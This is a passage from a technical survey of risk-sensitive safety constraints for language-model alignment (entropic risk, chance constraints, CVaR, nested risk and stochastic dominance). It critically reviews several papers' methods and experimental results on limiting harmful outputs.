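| E: 100 on 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.63% | 2.0 |

A chance constraint with α = 1% accepts all five models, but either bound would reject B, C and D. The exponential bound overstates B's violation rate by a factor of 20. Both bounds are also higher for D than for C, although the two models have the same violation rate, because D's violations lie further above the threshold. Training on either bound therefore relies on the severity scale, but checking the finished model by counting violations requires only the threshold.

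Entropic risk has a second interpretation that helps with the problem of hostile users. It equals the largest value of

E_Q[H] − (1/k) · KL(Q ‖ P)

over all distributions Q, where P is the original distribution of prompts and outputs. An imagined adversary picks Q to make harm as high as possible but pays for moving away from P. Apart from the sign of the score, *DARC* (2026) derives the adversary's best choice as Q = P · exp(kH)/Z, with Z making the probabilities add up to one. This is the formula for the optimal model in RLHF, with harm in place of reward. Substituting it back gives (1/k) · log Z, which is the entropic risk. It follows that the mean harm under any shifted distribution Q is at most the entropic risk plus KL(Q ‖ P)/k.

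*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses the same exponential weights in training to emphasize stretches of text with high loss. *DARC* applies entropic risk to rewards when selecting a model's output.

### Fine-tuning under a chance constraint

Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint to harmful fine-tuning, which occurs when a developer adapts a safe model to a new task and harmful examples in the new data undo its safety training. The researchers first aligned each model on 5,000 pairs of prompts and safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from the task and half harmful. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

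The constraint is the one described earlier, with τ = 0.1 and α = 5%. Here, H measures how much less likely a safe answer is than it was under the aligned model.

Let f be the loss on the new task, and let g be the average ramp value on the safe answers minus α, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction −∇f. A step of size η in direction d changes g by about η∇g · d, so to a first approximation the constraint holds after the step if

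g + η∇g · d ≤ 0.

If −∇f meets this condition, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise it takes the nearest direction that does:

d = −∇f − λ∇g, where λ = (g/η − ∇g · ∇f)/‖∇g‖².

Here λ sets the penalty for violations, like the multiplier in Safe RLHF, but the formula recalculates it from scratch at every step. The correction roughly doubles the time per step. The argument relies on small steps and exact gradients, but in practice each step estimates g and its gradient from ten safe answers, so sampling noise can cause violations of the constraint.

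After training, each model answered 700 held-out harmful prompts. An answer counted as harmful if a classifier assigned any category of harm a probability above 0.4. The table gives averages over three runs for the two fine-tuning methods.

| Model and task | Harmful, aligned | Harmful, plain fine-tuning | Harmful, chance constraint | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
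| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, AG News | 35.0% | 54.5% | 34.0% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, AG News | 54.6% | 67.2% | 53.6% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
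| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 78.6% | 91.5% | 78.5% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The method kept harm close to the aligned model's level in all nine cases, and increasing the amount of harmful data raised harm only slightly. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, when the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%, the harmful share of answers rose from 31.1% to 34.0% with the method and from 42.5% to 54.6% with plain fine-tuning.

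Entesari and Fazlyab say that the method consistently outperforms earlier defences, which is a little too strong. On Qwen-3.5-9B with SST-2, two earlier defences, AsFT and SafeLoRA, had slightly less harm and slightly higher accuracy, although the differences are within the variation between runs. The claim is more convincing on mathematics. On the smaller Qwen model, AsFT and SafeLoRA matched the new method on harm but solved about 14% of the problems, half as many as the new method.

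### What the 5% applies to

With a 5% tolerance, 34% to 79% of answers were harmful. The tolerance limits only the share of safe answers on a fixed list that may become noticeably less likely, and a model can keep those answers likely while writing harmful ones to other prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge this limitation and suggest applying a reward model to the model's own outputs instead.

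The aligned model is also a weak reference point. Alignment reduced harm on Qwen-3.5-4B but increased it on the other two models, from 43.4% to 54.6% on Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% on Llama. For those two, a constraint that holds harm at the aligned model's level allows more harm than the model produced before alignment.

Two further results suggest that the likelihood score is only loosely related to harmful behaviour. Entesari and Fazlyab varied α from 1% to 20% on Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, and the harmful share stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no trend. They present this as robustness, but it also means that α is not a useful control over how often the model gives harmful answers. In another experiment, they started from a safer version of the same model, which had been aligned with a method called Antibody and gave harmful answers to only 20.4% of prompts. After fine-tuning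 with the chance constraint, the share rose to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task. They think the likelihood score does not capture part of the extra safety, and note that they did not retune the settings for this model.

The paper claims more broadly that limiting how often safety failures occur works better than limiting average harm. Testing this would require a run with the same optimiser and a limit on average harm, which the paper doesn't include. An appendix compares the gradient correction with a Lagrangian method, but both enforce the same chance constraint, so the comparison is between optimisers.

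The settings make the distinction even less clear. The main experiments use the ramp with k = 10 and τ = 0.1, for which

max(1 + 10(H − 0.1), 0) = max(10H, 0).

Requiring max(H, 0)/0.1 to average at most 0.05 is the same as requiring max(H, 0) to average at most 0.005. The optimiser therefore constrained the average of the clipped score that Peng and colleagues use in RePO. This score gives every example that has become less likely the same weight in the gradient, regardless of how much its likelihood fell. The 5% guarantee follows from Markov's inequality, since 0.005/0.1 = 0.05.

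One appendix run, with k = 1, comes close to limiting the plain average. The ramp becomes max(0.9 + H, 0), which is a straight line for every example whose score stays above −0.9. This run did slightly better than the main setting: 30.3% of answers were harmful instead of 32.0%, and the 99th percentile of the harm probability was 0.902 instead of 0.930. But it isn't a fair test of averages, because its limit was also much stricter and can hold only if the safe answers become considerably more likely than before. The experiments show that correcting the gradient against a safety dataset protects a model during fine-tuning, but they don't show that the protection comes from using a chance constraint rather than an average.

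### Zero tolerance

Setting α = 0 requires the score to stay within the threshold with probability one, or "almost surely". *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) motivates this requirement with the example of aircraft, for which a 99% chance of landing safely may not be enough. The method gives each run a safety budget and subtracts the harm done at each step. The controller observes the remaining budget, and the penalty becomes infinite once the budget is gone.

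Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, extend the idea to text by treating each token as a step. They prove that if the best policy under this penalty has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget almost surely, because any positive probability of exceeding it would make the expected penalty infinite.

The proof requires non-negative costs, so that later text can't restore budget that has already been used. If costs could be negative, a harmless passage late in an answer could offset an earlier harmful one, which is safety compensation within a single output. Ji and colleagues assume non-negative costs, but their experiments use the Safe RLHF cost model, which often gives negative scores.

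The practical system, InferenceGuard, also departs from the theory. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one and searches among sampled continuations, keeping those that look helpful and within budget. If it finds nothing acceptable after a limited number of retries, it returns the best candidate anyway. With a budget of 10, it kept 91.04% of answers within budget on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3. Beaver-7B-v3 already had safety training, and 75.89% of its answers were within budget without InferenceGuard. The search raised the time per answer on Alpaca-7B from about 1 second to 71 seconds.

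One comparison in the appendix does support limiting frequency. On Alpaca, choosing the best of 500 answers with a Lagrangian penalty gave an average cost of −1.27, but only 52% of answers stayed within budget. A version of InferenceGuard had a worse average, −0.63, and kept 88% within budget. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the method with four times as many violations. (InferenceGuard selects answers by this budget, so its advantage on that measure is partly built in.)

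A system can reach 100% more simply by returning a fixed refusal whenever no candidate passes, provided the refusal itself passes. The guarantee is then exact, but it covers only the scorer's rating of the output. The same holds for *C-SafeGen* (2026), which splits an answer into claims and, at its strictest setting, requires a guard classifier to approve every one. A dangerous claim that the classifier approves by mistake still satisfies the constraint.

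Searching for an answer that passes the scorer can make it more common for a harmful answer to be approved by mistake. Suppose a model writes 128 harmful candidates for a prompt, and the scorer wrongly approves each with probability 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or about 99.9%. The system would almost always return a harmful answer to that prompt, yet its violation rate as measured by the scorer would be zero.

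## Limiting the average of the worst outputs

A tail-risk constraint, CVaR_α(H) ≤ c, accounts for both how often a model produces bad outputs and how bad they are. Model D from the earlier table scores 100 on 0.9% of its outputs and has a CVaR of 90 at α = 1%. Halving either the frequency or the score of those outputs would reduce the CVaR to 45. The constraint ignores every output outside the worst share α, so those outputs can't offset the harmful ones, as they can under a limit on the mean.

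Developers can use α to set CVaR anywhere between the mean score, at α = 1, and the worst score the model can produce, which CVaR approaches as α shrinks. Unlike value at risk, CVaR satisfies the axioms of a coherent risk measure. However, it needs a score that measures severity well at the top of the scale, where a judge whose scores stop at 10 is least informative.

Limiting this average is also difficult in practice, because whether an output belongs to the worst 1% depends on all the other outputs, and the boundary moves as the model trains. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that makes finding this boundary part of the optimisation.

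### Finding the tail by minimising

Write (H − η)₊ for the amount by which a score exceeds a trial threshold η, or zero if it doesn't. Then

CVaR_α(H) = min over η of { η + E[(H − η)₊]/α }.

To see why, raise η by a tiny amount ε. The first term grows by ε. Every score above η now exceeds it by ε less, so the second term shrinks by ε · P(H > η)/α. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

1 − P(H > η)/α.

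This is negative while more than a share α of outputs score above η, and positive once fewer do. The minimum lies where the share above η falls to α, which is the value at risk. At that point, the second term is the average amount by which the worst share α exceeds η, and adding η gives their average score. (The reward version in Liu and colleagues' paper has a maximum instead, because low rewards are the bad ones.)

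Take ten outputs with scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 60 and 100, and let α = 20%. The worst two average 80. The formula finds the same number without sorting:

| η | Outputs above η | Average excess over all ten | η + excess/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 19 | 95 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 | 85 |
| 20 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 40 | 2 | 8 | 80 |
| 60 | 1 | 4 | 80 |
| 80 | 1 | 2 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The minimum is flat between 20 and 60 because any threshold in that range separates the worst two outputs from the rest. Following the slope downhill from η = 0, with a step size of 10, leads to this range. At the start, four outputs in ten lie above the threshold, so the slope is 1 − 0.4/0.2 = −1 and η rises to 10. Three outputs then lie above it, and two steps of 5 take η to 20. There, only two outputs remain above the threshold, so the slope is zero and η stops changing.

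A badly placed threshold η can only make the expression too high, so finding one η for which the expression is at most c is enough to show that a model meets the limit c.

### Turning the formula into training

For a fixed η, the expression is an ordinary average, so the methods for limiting mean harm apply to it with (H − η)₊/α in place of H. If λ is the price of a unit of CVaR, the best model near the reference model is

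π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp((r − (λ/α)(H − η)₊)/β).

Outputs below η carry no safety penalty. Above it, each extra point of harm costs λ/α, which is 100λ when α = 1%. Training repeats four steps:

1. Sample outputs to a batch of prompts and score them.
2. Move the threshold: η ← η − s · (1 − p/α), where p is the share of the batch that scores above η and s is a step size.
3. Make the outputs above η less likely, each in proportion to its excess. The gradient of the tail term is E[(H − η)₊ · ∇log π(y | x)]/α.
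4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above c, and lower it otherwise.

Only the last step imposes a cap. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses this step to train simulated robots and vehicles. The method records the total cost of recent episodes, computes the CVaR of those totals, and changes λ in proportion to the gap between the CVaR and the limit. A separate network predicts the quantiles of future cost, and the controller uses the average of the worst ones as its penalty. The paper proves that if the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the CVaR estimate is wrong by at most δ/√α. At α = 1%, an error of one point in the quantiles can therefore become an error of ten points in the CVaR.

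On a task that limits a four-legged robot's speed, the method had an average cost of 3.6 and an ordinary Lagrangian method had 13.7, both under the limit of 25. The method also earned a higher reward, and it had the lowest average cost on seven of ten tasks. These averages don't show how bad the worst episodes were. The method also estimates rewards differently from the other methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting CVaR.

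The four steps do not require the output to be text. Diffusion and flow models generate an image by gradually transforming random noise, and developers can fine-tune them to raise a reward computed on the finished image. With η fixed, −(H − η)₊/α is such a reward. Some fine-tuning methods calculate how changing each pixel would alter the reward and pass that information back through the generator. An image that scores below η gives these methods nothing to learn from, because small changes to its pixels leave the reward at zero. The shortage of useful samples therefore affects image models too.

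Even with the formula, limiting CVaR is harder than limiting the mean. Suppose that α = 1%, one model always scores 50, and another scores 100 on 0.5% of its outputs and 0 on the rest. Both have a CVaR of 50. If each handles half of all requests, a quarter of the worst 1% of outputs score 100 and the rest score 50, so the combined CVaR is 62.5. Two models that meet a limit of 50 can therefore combine into one that breaks it. This cannot happen with a limit on the mean, and it means that Slater's condition no longer guarantees that the right λ recovers the best model. Training can settle on a solution that is only locally best. A pooled tail has only one threshold, η, so a developer can reduce this risk by training at several fixed values of η and comparing the results. A per-prompt tail needs a separate threshold for every prompt.

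### Why small tails need large batches

At α = 1%, about 37% of batches of 100 outputs contain no tail output, and most batches of a few dozen contain none either. For these batches, the safety term provides no signal for updating the model. When a tail output does appear, the factor 1/α multiplies its contribution by 100, so the safety signal is very large.

The gradient's typical error shrinks roughly as 1/√(αn), where αn is the number of tail outputs among n samples. A developer who is satisfied with 100 outputs per step for α = 1 would therefore need about 10,000 for α = 0.01. Outputs outside the tail take as much computation to generate and score as those in it.

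Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the mean squared error of their gradients that grows even faster, as 1/α². That bound must hold even when the threshold η is far from its correct value. If exactly a share α of outputs lies above η, the variance of the gradient with respect to η grows only as 1/α. Even at this slower rate, lowering α from 10% to 0.1% would take about a hundred times as many samples for the same precision.

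A second problem is that a batch of failures contains few good answers to learn from. If a model answers a hostile prompt badly every time, training can make each bad answer less likely without showing the model what to write instead.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues credit Chaudhary and colleagues with introducing risk aversion to language-model fine-tuning. Chaudhary and colleagues designed their method around this second problem. They start from a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text, so it produces some good outputs from the beginning. Reinforcement learning first uses every output in the batch, then reduces the share it uses at a constant rate until only the worst fraction α remains. With a batch of 100 and α = 20%, training would begin on all 100 outputs and finish on the 20 with the lowest reward. The method selects these outputs by sorting the batch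 instead of using the threshold η.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The models had to continue film reviews from the IMDB dataset so that they became positive, or continue comments from Jigsaw and web text from RealToxicityPrompts without toxicity. A sentiment or toxicity classifier supplied the reward and also scored the results.

On the most negative film reviews, untrained GPT-2 wrote continuations with an average negativity score of 2.61. Ordinary RLHF reduced this to 1.16, and risk-averse training reduced it to 0.44. The last two figures varied considerably across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The toxicity results varied less. On the hardest prompts, risk-averse training lowered the classifier's score from RLHF's −1.69 to −2.06 on Jigsaw, and from −2.56 to −2.83 on RealToxicityPrompts. In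 a single run with GPT-J on film reviews, negativity fell from 1.51 to 1.11.

The researchers chose the tail by how negative or toxic the prompts were and then averaged the scores of the continuations, so these figures are not CVaRs of the models' outputs. The results show that the method does better on hard prompts on average, but a model could do well on this measure and still occasionally write something terrible in response to a hard or an easy prompt.

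Chaudhary and colleagues found that their models did better than RLHF across all prompts, although one would expect training on the worst outputs to lower the average reward. On film reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76. Because RLHF maximises average reward minus the KL penalty, another method can earn a higher average only if it moves further from the reference model or if RLHF has not converged. The fluency results fit the first explanation. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to a piece of real text, rose from 44.3 with RLHF to 47.4 with risk-averse training, and it rose again as α fell. The gain in the tail may therefore come partly from optimising the reward harder and not from the focus on bad outputs. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the reference model would help to separate these two causes.

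Risk-averse training maximises the CVaR of reward, with the usual KL penalty. It sets no cap on harm, and its single reward has to measure both quality and safety. It would need a separate harm score H and a multiplier to satisfy CVaR_α(H) ≤ c.

### One model for many tail fractions

Liu and colleagues train one model that receives α along with the prompt, so a developer can set one level of caution for medical advice and another for fiction without training two models. Each training step draws eight prompts, assigns each an α of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and samples 32 answers per prompt. A small network predicts η from the prompt and α, and is trained with the threshold update described above. Like risk-averse training, the method maximises the CVaR of reward and does not impose a cap.

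The model receives α through small additions to its attention layers, which control how each token draws on earlier ones. There are five sets of additions, and another small network sets the mix for each α. On the smallest model tested, this added about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to training time. Stating α in the prompt worked less well.

One way to save compute is to train separate models for α = 0.1 and α = 0.9 and blend their next-token scores. Liu and colleagues explain why this can fail. Suppose a balanced answer has a 1% probability under both models, because one almost always refuses and the other almost always complies. Blending complete answers equally means taking the geometric mean of each answer's two probabilities, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The balanced answer then has a probability of only about 5%, although it may be the right answer for an intermediate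 α.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The researchers sampled 64 answers per prompt to estimate the tail. The table shows their results converted so that lower is better in every column. "Cost" comes from a Safe RLHF cost model, and the other two scores are classifier probabilities.

| Model | Cost, worst 20% | Cost, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% | Negative sentiment, worst 20% | Negative sentiment, worst 80% |
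|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.83 | 2.38 | 0.460 | 0.400 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.1 | −8.48 | −9.14 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.9 | −5.57 | −8.74 | 0.292 | 0.094 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| One model, α as input | −8.54 | −9.19 | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The paper doesn't report the plain average, and the nearest substitute is the average over the worst 80% of outputs. On that measure, training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 did not increase harm or toxicity, but it made film reviews more negative. The single model nearly matched separate models trained for each α, though a language model comparing their answers chose those of the separate models slightly more often in most comparisons.

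However, some of these numbers cannot be right. For the risk-averse model with α = 0.9, the worst 26 of 64 answers have an average toxicity of 0.191, for a total of about 4.97. The worst 39 have an average of 0.121, for a total of about 4.72. The total cannot fall, because those 39 include the first 26 and toxicity is never negative. The sentiment figures for the same model are also impossible, because they imply that one group of answers had an average probability of about 1.5.

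The results for larger models are also doubtful. The paper gives 28 cost figures for the untrained model, the same model with α in its prompt, and the five risk-averse models, and every figure changes by exactly 0.05 between Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, a model 40 times as large. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from a different company and has had its own safety training, the figures differ from Pythia-70M's by only 0.11 to 0.13. Separate training runs would be extremely unlikely to produce this pattern. The method follows from the mathematics and may well work, but these experiments are poor evidence for it until someone repeats them.

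Even taken at face value, these results concern broad tails. The smallest α in training was 0.1, which leaves about three tail answers among the 32 for each prompt. At α = 0.01, nearly three quarters of prompts would have no tail answer at all. The paper also leaves open how to choose α. It notes that other fields have no accepted procedure either, and advises operators in medicine, law and emergency response to restrict users to a range of α that has passed testing.

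### Risk measured token by token

The methods so far compute one harm score for a complete answer and apply CVaR to that score. A nested risk measure instead applies CVaR at every token, working backwards from the finished answers. The risk of a partial answer is the CVaR, over possible next tokens, of the risks of the answers one token longer.

The nested risk can be much higher than the CVaR of the complete answer. Suppose a model opens one answer in ten by agreeing to a dangerous request, and one in ten of those answers scores 100. All other answers score 0, and α = 10%. Overall, 1% of answers score 100, so the worst 10% average 10, which is the CVaR of the complete answer. The nested calculation starts with what follows the opening. Once the model has agreed, the worst 10% of continuations score 100, so the risk is 100. The model agrees in 10% of answers, and these are the worst 10% of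 openings, so the nested risk at the start is also 100. Taking the worst tenth of the worst tenth amounts to looking at the worst 1% of answers. Over hundreds of tokens, nesting can bring the measure close to the score of the worst answer the model could write.

The reason to accept this severity is time consistency. Suppose two plans have the same costs up to a later stage, and at that stage the first is at least as safe as the second, whatever has happened by then. A risk measure is time-consistent if the first plan is then always at least as safe when judged from the start. CVaR applied to complete answers fails this test. Let α = 50%, and suppose half of all answers begin with opening U and half with opening V. Answers that begin with V always score 0. After U, plan A always scores 60, while plan B scores 70 or 0 with equal probability.

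- At the start, the worst half of A's answers averages 60, and the worst half of B's averages 35. B looks safer.
- After U, the CVaR is 60 for A and 70 for B. A looks safer.
- After V, the plans are equal.

A planner who chose B at the start would want to switch to A whenever U occurred. Nested CVaR gives 60 for A and 70 for B both at the start and after U, so the preference stays the same.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, choose nested risk because it allows this backward calculation, which reinforcement learning relies on. They note that applying risk to the complete outcome generally makes the best decision depend on the whole history. This is a serious problem for a robot that observes only its present position, but a language model receives the prompt and every token written so far. The Rockafellar–Uryasev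 formula also removes much of the difficulty, because fixing η reduces the problem to limiting an ordinary average, for which ordinary backward calculation works. Users receive complete answers, so the risk of a complete answer is usually more relevant. The case for nesting is stronger when early steps can themselves cause harm, as when a model sends messages or runs commands before it finishes.

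Their method, risk-aware stepwise alignment, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, as SACPO does, and learns directly from comparisons of answers. It adds a term to the second step's training objective:

D = Σₜ Φ(log π_h(z | sₜ) − log π(z | sₜ)).

Here π_h is the helpful model from the first step, π is the model in training, sₜ is the text before token t, and z is a possible next token drawn from π_h. Φ is the risk measure, either CVaR or entropic risk. If Φ were the mean, each term would be the KL divergence between the two models at that token. The new term therefore measures how far the safety step has moved the model's next-token probabilities, counting extreme changes more heavily, and it contains no harm score. The theory begins with a limit on risk-adjusted cost, but the training objective omits that limit. The practical version replaces the multiplier with a fixed, deliberately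 large value, then averages the weights of the helpful model and the safer one in a proportion the developer chooses.

In tests based on Alpaca-7B, Zhang and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Their method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than Safe RLHF or SACPO. Their evidence about the tail is that harmlessness scores were higher and less spread out across the 83 prompts. This is encouraging, but with one answer per prompt, the worst 1% of those 83 answers would be less than one answer.

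A second test, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used 569 recorded interactions from the R-Judge benchmark. SACPO correctly passed 23% of the safe cases and caught 83% of the harmful ones. The version with CVaR passed 49% and caught 81%, while the version with entropic risk passed 31% and caught 91%. These rates measure how well a model recognises harm in an interaction, not how well it avoids rare severe harm in its own answers.

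## Limiting the whole distribution of harm

An expected constraint, a chance constraint and a tail-risk constraint each limit one feature of the harm distribution, so a model can meet any one of them and still have become worse in the other two respects. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (March 2026), Chittepu and colleagues instead compare whole distributions. They want the new model to be no more harmful than the reference model at every quantile, so that nobody has to decide which part of the distribution matters most. For example, the new model's median output should be no more harmful than the reference model's, and the same should hold for the output at the edge of each model's worst 1%.

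### No worse at any quantile

Write H₀ for the harm score of the reference model's outputs and H for the new model's. The condition is

VaR_p(H) ≤ VaR_p(H₀) for every p between 0 and 1.

Statisticians say that H₀ has **first-order stochastic dominance** over H, because the larger quantity is the one that dominates. An equivalent condition is that P(H > τ) ≤ P(H₀ > τ) for every τ, which is a chance constraint at every threshold with the reference model's violation rate as the limit. The mean and CVaR are averages of quantiles, so they can't exceed the reference model's values either.

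Suppose that three models give ten outputs each, with these scores in order:

| Model | Scores, best to worst | Mean | CVaR of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 | 24 | 70 |
| F | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 40, 50, 70 | 19 | 60 |
| G | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 70, 100 | 17 | 85 |

Model F is no worse than the reference model in any position, so it meets the condition. Model G has lower mean harm than F, but it fails because its two worst outputs are more harmful than the reference model's.

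The condition uses only the order of the scores, so stretching the top of the scale would not change whether F or G satisfies it. Like a chance constraint, it works even if the scores don't measure damage.

The drawback of this condition is that it leaves many pairs of models unranked. Five of the ten pairs among models A to E in the earlier table are incomparable, including all four that involve model A. Replacing B with A would eliminate the criminal instructions but would fail the condition because mild rudeness would become more common.

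The comparison also does not account for which prompt each output answers. A model could start giving dangerous medical advice and stop giving equally dangerous chemical advice without changing any quantile of the pooled distribution.

Researchers applied dominance to language models before anyone used it to limit harm. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) used stochastic orders, with significance tests, to compare finished models on their tails as well as their averages. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) used dominance in training. DPO trains a model with the aim that each preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected answer paired with it. Melnyk and colleagues' method requires only that the distribution of gains for all the preferred answers dominate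 the distribution for all the rejected ones, so the answers don't have to come in pairs. Its loss function penalises every quantile at which dominance fails.

### From dominance to a minimum gain

The reference model is no worse than itself, so dominance alone would allow a developer to change nothing. Chittepu and colleagues therefore require an improvement of a given size. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), adds up the quantile gaps in the new model's favour:

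gain = ∫₀¹ w(p) · max(VaR_p(H₀) − VaR_p(H), 0) dp ≥ κ.

With all the weights w(p) equal to 1, model F has a gain of 5 and model G a gain of 10. Other weights direct the requirement towards a particular risk measure:

- **Mean:** w(p) = 1 everywhere.
- **Quantile:** all the weight is at p = α.
- **CVaR:** w(p) = 1/α for p ≤ α, and 0 elsewhere.
- **Linear:** w(p) = 2(1 − p), which falls steadily from 2 at the worst quantile to 0 at the best.
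- **Power:** w(p) = 3(1 − p)² in the version tested.
- **Exponential:** w(p) is proportional to exp(−3p) in the version tested, and falls from about 3.2 to 0.16.

Chittepu and colleagues also tested the Wang weighting from insurance pricing. All of these weightings except the single quantile define spectral risk measures, which never give a worse quantile less weight than a better one. However, weights that are zero outside the tail no longer limit the whole distribution. With CVaR weights at α = 10%, the other 90% can get worse without affecting the gain.

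### Gains can hide losses

The paper describes weighted dominance as a universal way to control spectral risk, which holds only under a condition. Define the loss as the same weighted sum with H and H₀ exchanged, so that it counts the quantiles at which the new model is worse. The identity behind the paper's result is then

fall in weighted risk = gain − loss.

RAD sets a minimum gain but doesn't limit the loss. Chittepu and colleagues state that the risk is certain to fall by κ only if the losses, which they call reverse violations, are zero.

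With equal weights and κ = 10, model G meets the constraint even though it violates dominance, which the constraint is meant to enforce. G's mean falls by only 7, because its loss is 3, and its CVaR at α = 20% rises from 70 to 85. Model F satisfies dominance, since it is no worse than the reference at any quantile, but it fails the constraint because its gain is 5.

With CVaR weights at α = 20%, G would fail because its two worst outputs both got worse, but the problem remains. Suppose the two worst of ten outputs score 40 and 50 for the reference model, and 0 and 100 for the new model. The weighted gain is 20 and the weighted loss is 25, so the new model passes at κ = 10 even though its CVaR is 50, compared with 45 for the reference model.

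A developer could close this gap by also capping the loss, or by limiting the weighted risk directly. With CVaR weights, the direct limit is the ordinary tail-risk constraint, with c set to the reference model's CVaR minus κ. RAD's version does not clearly add anything to that constraint.

In practice the losses may be small. Chittepu and colleagues write that they typically approach zero as training converges, although the paper reports only gain minus loss. There is also some theoretical reason to expect small losses. If reward and harm were unrelated among the answers to each prompt, the reweighting by exp((r − λH)/β) described earlier would move probability from higher harm scores to lower ones, and no quantile would get worse. This holds even if the constraint limits only expected harm. Losses can appear when the more harmful answers are also the more helpful ones, as with detailed instructions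 for a crime.

### How RAD trains a model

To estimate the gain, RAD samples outputs from both models, computes the quantiles of their scores and compares them level by level. The result is also the solution of an **optimal-transport** problem, which pairs each reference output with an output of the new model so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty for each pair is the amount by which the reference score is higher, or zero if it isn't. If the reference scores are 60 and 80 and the new ones are 50 and 70, pairing them in order gives a total of 10 + 10 = 20, while the crossed pairing gives 0 + 30 = 30. Melnyk and colleagues had already used the general theorem that pairing in order gives the lowest total whenever the penalty is a convex function of the difference.

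The transport form lets RAD smooth the objective, which otherwise has kinks where quantiles cross. RAD allows each output's weight to be divided among several partners and adds a small incentive to spread it. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the best division. It starts from a table of all pairs, with more weight on those that add less to the objective, and alternately rescales the rows and columns until each output's total weight equals its share.

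Training then adds a safety bonus to each output's reward. With equal weights and no smoothing, the bonus is λ times the share of quantiles that are at or above the output's score and have already improved on the reference model. RAD adjusts λ during training, as Safe RLHF does.

For model G, this rule gives outputs that score 0 a bonus of 0.4λ, because four of the ten positions have improved. Outputs that score 70 or 100 get no bonus. Training therefore favours the harmless outputs, but the safety term doesn't distinguish between the two harmful scores, even though G is worse than the reference in that part of the distribution.

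A further simplification weakens the link to severity even where the model has improved. The exact gradient of a quantile q is

∇q = −∇P(H ≤ q)/f(q),

where f(q) is the density of scores at q, a measure of how many outputs score close to it. The density is unknown, so RAD leaves it out. But scores are sparse in the tail, and dividing by a small density would make the tail's gradient larger. For normally distributed scores, the density at the 99th percentile is about a fifteenth of the density at the median, so RAD gives the 99th percentile about a fifteenth of the relative weight that the exact formula would.

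Without the density, the bonus depends on an output's rank rather than its score. Once every quantile has improved, the equal-weights version gives the worst output in a batch almost no bonus, whether it scores 60 or 600. An expected constraint would penalise a score of 600 ten times as heavily as a score of 60. With CVaR weights, every output outside the tail gets the full bonus, and inside the tail the bonus shrinks by the same amount with each worse output. The names of the weightings therefore only roughly describe what RAD trains for.

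Chittepu and colleagues take the approximation from *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2025), which limits a quantile of cost directly. Li et al. add a "tilted" update to compensate for the uneven density, but RAD's formula does not include this correction.

### Seven weightings and Safe RLHF

RAD's experiment comes closest in this literature to a controlled comparison of the different limits. Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on general instructions to make the reference model. They trained a reward model and a cost model on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness and harm. From this common starting point, they trained models with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, and with RAD under seven weightings, using three random seeds for each.

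They set κ = 10 for RAD. The reference model's average cost was about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10. The two requirements match when RAD limits the mean. With the other weightings, one requirement may be stricter than the other, because lowering the average of the worst 10% by ten points may be easier or harder than lowering the overall mean by ten.

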